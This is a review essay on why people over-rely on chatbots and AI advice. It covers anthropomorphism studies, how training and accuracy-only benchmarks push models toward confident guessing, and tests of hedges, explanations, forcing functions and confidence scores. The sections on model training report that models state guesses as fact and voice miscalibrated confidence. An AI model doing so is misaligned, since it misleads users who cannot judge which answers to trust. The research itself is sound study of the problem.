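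Participants who more often used companion chatbots and similar apps rated ChatGPT as more conscious and followed its advice less, which fits the example of the companion user who doubts the facts.

Rating ChatGPT as good at "knowing" and "memory" comes close to saying that its answers about countries are likely to be right, which makes the intelligence result less surprising. Part of what Colombatto and colleagues measured as mental-state attribution was probably belief in accuracy. The experience ratings are a better test of whether seeing a chatbot as a being with an inner life leads people to rely on it, and higher experience ratings went with less reliance.

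Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, but acknowledge that feelings might count in its favour on questions about relationships or mental health. The experiment measured beliefs people already had, so it can't show that these beliefs caused anyone to accept or reject advice.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found a similar division across more than 2,000 interactions. A model's perceived competence predicted how much people trusted it, but not how human-like they thought it was. Its perceived warmth and understanding predicted both. People can evidently judge a model competent without seeing it as human-like, but a warm manner may affect both judgements.

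### Machines, tools and companions

To test causes, researchers have to change what people believe. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this with videos under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are useful for, and a third presented them as companions with intentions. The videos were otherwise as similar as possible. A fourth group watched no video.

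In the first study, 470 people then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities. On a seven-point scale, the group that watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the others for both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Yet this group did not report more trust in the models' outputs. Its trust rating was the lowest of the four groups, at 4.31, and the rating from the group that watched the tool video was the highest, at 4.77.

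The second study, with 604 people, measured reliance. Participants answered eight of Kim and colleagues' factual questions with the help of the same fictional chatbot, Theta. This time, Theta gave self-contradictory explanations for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

Participants agreed with Theta about equally often whichever video they had seen, from 74.4% after the tool video to 76.6% after the companion video. But the machine video made them more sensitive to contradictions. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85.2% of consistent answers and 62.3% of inconsistent ones, compared with 87.3% and 57.1% in the machine group.

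This extra caution did not necessarily help. Half of the inconsistent answers were right, and participants rejected right answers along with wrong ones, so across the whole study they were about 45% accurate whether or not Theta was consistent. They agreed with 70.7% of Theta's right answers and 79.7% of its wrong ones. As a result, about 47% of the answers they accepted were right, slightly fewer than if they had accepted everything. Filtering may work better on easier questions, but here it was far below Iizuka's 0.9.

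Chen and colleagues also found that people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotional capacities did not significantly predict agreement. This partly matches Colombatto and colleagues' result, and it may explain why the companion video had no visible effect on reliance. Each extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first study, which would raise the agreement rate from about 75.5% to only 77%. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such a small change.

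### When human-like features do raise trust

Other experiments have found that human-like features make people more trusting. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 people aged 18 to 90 interact with a simulated language model. Some only read its replies, while others also heard them spoken. Those who heard the voice saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The system referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Using "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk, but only in one of the contexts tested.

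Adding a voice to the same information doesn't make it more accurate, so the result is evidence that a human-like feature can distort judgements of accuracy. But it doesn't show that belief in a mind was the reason, because a voice may also sound confident or make the information easier to follow, and participants who had both speech and text received everything twice.

Research on earlier systems suggests the same. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features, and another in which seeing a robot as human-like was among the strongest predictors of trusting and obeying it. This added trust may not last once a system makes mistakes. According to *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of design choices, using "I" and emotional language makes a model seem more credible but also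 raises expectations, so a single failure can make users angrier.

Making a chatbot more human-like had no overall effect on trust in the largest experiment to test this with a live chatbot. In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people in six countries and varied how human-like the chatbot was. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed, and expressed warmth. Users rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version, on a five-point scale, and wrote more messages to it. But they did not rate it as more competent, intelligent or conscious.

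Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The average amounts they gave the two versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out even a small effect of 0.2. The effect may still vary by country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with a human-like appearance but a factual tone, but each version had only about 100 users per country.

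*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) also found that human-like cues made an AI adviser seem more human without directly changing trust. A human-like communication style raised the adviser's average human-likeness rating from 3.71 to 4.00, and a photograph of a person raised it from 3.75 to 3.95.

These results conflict less if human-like features raise trust mainly when they also make a system seem more capable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues favour this explanation, since their design changed neither perceived competence nor trust. Their evidence is limited, though, because handing over points in a game is different from believing a factual claim, and participants mostly chatted about everyday topics such as food. Cohn and colleagues asked directly about the accuracy of information, so their result is more relevant to over-reliance, even though they measured what people said rather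 than what they did.

Lack and colleagues make a similar argument on theoretical grounds. They call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference. In their account, seeing a system as a thinking thing makes it a candidate for difficult judgements, but people hand those judgements over only if they also think it knows more than they do. The claim about superior knowledge fits the experiments well, but the claim about seeing a thinking thing seems too strong, because people also defer to systems that show few signs of a mind. For example, a police officer relied on a "93% match", and physicians withheld an effective drug because of a two-word label.

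### Correcting one belief

If the two beliefs are partly separate, correcting one may leave the other in place or even strengthen it. Someone who accepts the machine heuristic would treat the fact that a chatbot is only a machine as a reason to believe its output. A company that convinces users its chatbot has no feelings therefore has little reason to expect them to rely on it less. In Colombatto and colleagues' data, people who attributed fewer feelings to ChatGPT followed its advice slightly more. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who watched the tool video reported more trust than those who watched the companion video, and people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched no video.

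Convincing users that a chatbot doesn't reason or know things would probably do more, since these are the attributions that predict reliance. It would matter most to people who accept an answer because they think the chatbot has worked it out. Lack and colleagues argue that some products encourage this belief by presenting the model's intermediate text as "reasoning" or showing status labels such as "evaluating", though these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Someone who learns this loses a reason to believe the answer, but they still wouldn't know how often such answers are wrong and might reject good answers along with bad ones.

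Correcting the belief in accuracy may have a limited effect on the belief in a mind. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants rated language models' mental capacities before using Theta, and others did so afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, cognitive ratings were 5.83 before use and 5.41 after. In the tool group, they were 5.33 and 4.79. There was no such difference in the other two groups, and across all groups emotional ratings did not differ significantly. Seeing a chatbot contradict itself may therefore make it seem less intelligent without making it seem less capable of feeling, just as people don't usually conclude that a friend who gets a fact wrong has no feelings.

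## How model training shapes expressed confidence

A chatbot's wording can hide how uncertain the model was. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented multiple-choice question on which a model gives option C a probability of 46%. No other option has a higher probability, so the software selects C and has the model write an explanation. Someone who reads only the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 95%, but the correct answer is A.

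Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in an answer, such as 46%, in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. On an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true". Or they can ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears.

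In Steyvers and colleagues' tests of three models, model confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Much of this information about accuracy is lost when models put their confidence into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared 23 openly available models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by repeated sampling, hedging phrases and, last, percentages that the models wrote out. Some stated confidence levels were below 25% on questions with four options, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

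On open questions, the average token probability did slightly worse than hedging phrases, because it mostly reflects how fluent the text is.

### Pretraining

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. The average loss is then

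−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

where p is now the probability of "yes". This is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At p = 0.99 it is 1.39. Pretraining therefore rewards probabilities that match frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reproduce data from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

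However, this kind of uncertainty is in the probabilities the model assigns to many possible replies, and the user sees only one of them. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365. The software picks one, and the reply gives it as flatly as it would give Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known. They got three different wrong dates, but someone who asked once would not have seen that the answers varied.

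The same paper proves a lower limit on these errors. It imagines using the model to sort statements, half of them correct and half random falsehoods, by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. If the model is calibrated and there are far more possible falsehoods than correct statements, then

share of generated statements that are false ≳ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

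When a model can't tell a correct birthday from the 364 false ones, it assigns false dates most of the probability that should go to the correct one. The factor of 2 arises because correct statements make up only half of the sorting test but all of the error-free training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

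A finished product can avoid such errors despite this limit. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never make one. Later training could in principle teach a model to do something similar.

### Training on human preferences

Developers next train the model to follow instructions and to produce replies that people like. Typically, raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to produce replies that the second scores highly. If raters favour confident answers, this training makes confident wording more common, whether or not the answers are right.

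There is some evidence that training encourages models to express high confidence. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier work in which the models that score replies tended to favour confident ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found models favour decisiveness over hedging, and another study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were.

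Terranova and colleagues also compared pretrained models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The further training generally made the models' internal probabilities better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but worse calibrated. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time, and 99% to answers that are right 80% of the time, it ranks the two groups correctly but its probabilities are much too high. The confidence models expressed in words or numbers became better calibrated, partly because the trained models were better at following the instruction to state it. The comparison covers everything developers did after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

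Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so a lucky guess stated as fact receives the same reward as a well-founded answer. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this "leaves the confidence unsupervised".

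### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading.

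Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 400 right. If one model guesses on those 400 and the other abstains, the first scores about 640 and the second scores 600. The model that guesses ranks higher when only correct answers count, even though it makes about 360 errors and the other makes none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The average score for answering is then

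p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering pays only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 and the average score is 4p − 3:

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score for answering | Average score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.6 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.2 | 0 |

Under this rule, the guessing model's total falls to 640 − 3 × 360 = −440, while the abstaining model still scores 600. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.) The payment rule in the film-question experiments had equal gains and losses, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

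A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard. For each of 4,326 factual questions, four leading models of late 2025 generated two answers and checked whether they were consistent. If they weren't, the model gave no answer. The published scores imply roughly these shares:

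| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth. But it lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule for wrong answers, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

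This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence they cause. Raters' preference for confident text could produce much the same behaviour. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that changing the benchmarks leaves a practical problem, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A student who wants essay ideas may welcome a guess, but a guess about the load limit of a lift would be dangerous.

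### OpenAI's ranking and what models do

"Why Language Models Hallucinate," written mostly by OpenAI researchers, notes that the company's own guidance ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The paper calls this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, the ranking fits a penalty of either 0.01 or 9 points for a wrong answer. Under the first penalty, an answer is worth giving if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right, while the second requires more than a 90% chance.

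When the question states the penalty, researchers can test whether a model answers only when it is confident enough. With a penalty of 3, a model that answers only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right should score zero or more on average. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. This means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

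The models gave fewer answers as the penalty stated in the instructions rose, and stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But they still answered too many questions. Declining more questions also doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable. With no stated penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, yet only about 55% of its answers were right, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.

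### What people infer from the wording

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well models convey their uncertainty to users. They had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. With the models' normal explanations, participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

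In a second experiment, the researchers began explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also varied the length, from a bare statement to a long explanation with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations made them no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If raters react in the same way when they compare replies, preference training will reward length as well as confidence.

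Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the responses where the two matched, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better one. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

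### "I'm not sure, but..."

In a 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

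| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedging significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedging had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They were still no more accurate than people who had no AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet.

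The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no clue about which answers were wrong. Participants were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers. The benefit seems to have come from general caution, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same caution would mostly lead people to check or reject correct answers.

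Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, citing this experiment, but Microsoft also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that designers should test them with real users. A more recent experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), supports the warning. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens increased people's agreement with the AI without making them better at detecting errors. A single marking for the AI's whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on relations within the AI's answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, as if they took the markings as a substitute for checking.

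### Do hedges mean anything consistent?

A model that uses "probably" differently from most people could still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan measured a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more replies to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a given phrase.

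Different phrases had similar average confidence, and the averages shifted between datasets. For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one dataset differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and by 26 on questions from another. A user who had worked out what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers about one subject would have to work it out again for the next.

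Most models seemed to rank phrases in a fairly consistent order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A hedge may therefore indicate lower confidence even when the choice between "likely" and "possibly" means little.

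Readers also interpret hedges imprecisely. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language what range of confidence hedged answers expressed. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers assigned lower figures than the other groups did to phrases meant to express high certainty. A model that hedges appropriately for readers of one language may therefore sound too sure or too doubtful in another.

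### Training models to report uncertainty

Newer training methods reward models for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. Many use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average result to a model that reports its true chance of being right. One such rule deducts (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is p, the average deduction is

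p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability of being right, p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% confidence and 0.40 for stating 100%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that its training method, DCPO, improved calibration in models from several families while keeping accuracy competitive. Those models write a confidence score, such as 0.83, after each answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which instead trains models' wording and improved how well their hedges matched their confidence.

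These results are about models and don't show that people would accept fewer wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggests that people would judge such a model's reliability better. Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment suggests that some would respond to a warning by looking for a better answer. Neither study used a model trained in this way. A direct test would randomly assign people to the original or the retrained model, let them look things up, and count the wrong answers they accepted and the right answers they rejected.

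### The cost of uninformative hedging

A hedge is useful only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong:

| How the chatbot hedges | Answers hedged | Wrong among hedged | Wrong among unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 25 | 60% | 7% |
| On half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones | 50 | 20% | 20% |
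| On every answer | 100 | 20% | – |

A user who checks only the hedged answers can find 15 errors in 25 checks with the first chatbot, but only 10 errors in 50 checks with the second, which is no better than checking answers at random. The third gives no indication of which answers to check first. Users who notice that hedged answers are no less reliable than the others have good reason to ignore the hedges.

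People who find out whether hedged answers were correct would probably learn to discount useless hedges. An experiment with eight questions is too short to show this, but Jones and colleagues' participants did learn from feedback to rely less on a chatbot that was always wrong. People who had learned to discount hedges might go on ignoring them after an update made them informative.

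## Which interface designs change reliance

Hedging answers at random makes people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. Explanations, confidence scores and delays can have the same effect. A good design reduces acceptance of wrong outputs without reducing acceptance of right ones.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly. With the original interface, users accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. One redesign makes users more cautious about every answer, while another makes them reject more of the wrong answers only:

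| Interface | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 16 | 80 |
| More caution about everything | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| More caution about wrong answers only | 76 | 10 | 86 |

With the original interface, users make 80 correct decisions, no more than if they had accepted every answer. General caution stops them accepting six wrong answers but makes them reject 12 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might if the wrong answer means a missed cancer. Selective caution is an improvement regardless of which error does more harm.

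Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose using signal detection theory to score people who check an AI's work. The theory distinguishes a person's general willingness to accept answers from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of that ability is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

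where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the example, d′ is 0.80 with the original interface and 0.84 with general caution, so users have hardly become better judges. With selective caution it is 1.64.

### Explanations

Developers often add explanations in the hope that users will notice faulty reasoning. Early studies seemed to confirm this, because people made better decisions when they were shown explanations. But the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their decisions.

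In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone helped by the AI saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument.

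On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of its choice were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

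For the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to be wary. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their decisions were no more accurate overall.

Explanations in fluent prose have a stronger effect. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right on ten of them. The AI's prediction came with a confidence score alone, a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

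| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* emphasizes the 21-point drop. More than two thirds of that drop also occurred without an explanation. Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, written explanations work better than a confidence score alone if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 42% of cases. But that calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

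Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. This is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because the physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Columbia quotes Xu as explaining that an expert can check the AI's reasons against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat them as part of the evidence.

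Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Written explanations helped them least, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, however, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7%, though 20 of them got worse.

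### Formats for a language model's explanation

The wording and layout of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked without GPT-4. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

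| Format | GPT-4 right | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges cover both right and wrong explanations. Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw none, so the acceptance rates don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Those who saw it did better mainly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses and because the model, when prompted to reason in steps, was right about one more case. They were still ahead after adjustment for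 how often the model was right.

The five-item list did worst, although doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Its first item was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. But each format was wrong on only four to seven cases, and not always the same ones, so the list's mistakes may have been more convincing. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

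### Outputs that are easy to check

Explanations might fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give the example of estimating the calories in a photographed meal. Even if the AI lists its estimate for each ingredient, someone who wants to check the total still has to estimate every ingredient. Someone who doesn't want to do the task is unlikely to check the explanation either.

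They tested this idea in five experiments in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because finding a route through a large one takes much longer than following a suggested route. Explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers on easy mazes, but on harder ones, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance further, as did higher pay for accuracy. In the last experiment, people placed a higher money value on explanations when they were easy to follow or the mazes were hard.

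A related design leaves out part of the explanation, so users have to complete it themselves. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected errors in short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Making people work harder seems to have no benefit when checking is already easy.

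These results probably apply best to tasks where the evidence is on the screen. If the tumour-cell software displayed a box around each cell it counted, a pathologist could check one corner of the slide in seconds. A chatbot's paragraph about Monica's car, however well written, gives the reader nothing to check unless it links to a source. Sources did help people who used the fictional chatbot Theta, although most of them never opened one.

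### Deciding first and other forced pauses

Designers can make an output harder to accept without thinking when people won't check it voluntarily. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and medicine and aviation have long used them in the form of checklists and "time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

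In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The three forcing designs worked about equally well.

When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, participants chose that ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They chose the correct ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, a large improvement, but people who had no AI chose correctly for the same meals 49% of the time.

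Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of design (56% and 57%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs were therefore partly selective, preventing more errors per wrong suggestion than they caused per right one. But right suggestions were three times as common, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared.

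Forcing designs also have drawbacks. A 30-second wait on each case adds 50 minutes per 100 cases. Participants rated these designs more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Those who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that lets users choose their favourite interface may get one that encourages over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

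Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mostly help people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient to remove by 21 percentage points among people high in this trait and 17 among people low in it. But on the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, only people high in the trait improved significantly.

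Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

Xu and colleagues tested the order of decisions. Half of their participants diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's output, and the other half saw the output first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for the public or for physicians. Seeing the AI first raised the share of "deferential" participants, by 19 percentage points among physicians who received written explanations. But the study counted participants as deferential if they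 misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong, and the task was hard enough that a physician who ignored the AI could easily meet that definition.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A doctor who has already decided may dismiss right suggestions as well as wrong ones. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly object that people who answer first become anchored to their own answer. They discuss systems that instead present evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending one, or that ask questions about the user's reasoning.

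### Confidence scores and error rates

A confidence score could make people selectively cautious in less time than a pause, because it shows them which outputs to doubt. Some people use it this way. Bansal and colleagues' participants gave 409 descriptions of how they had used the AI, of which 90 mentioned its confidence and 24 mentioned a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. One participant accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%.

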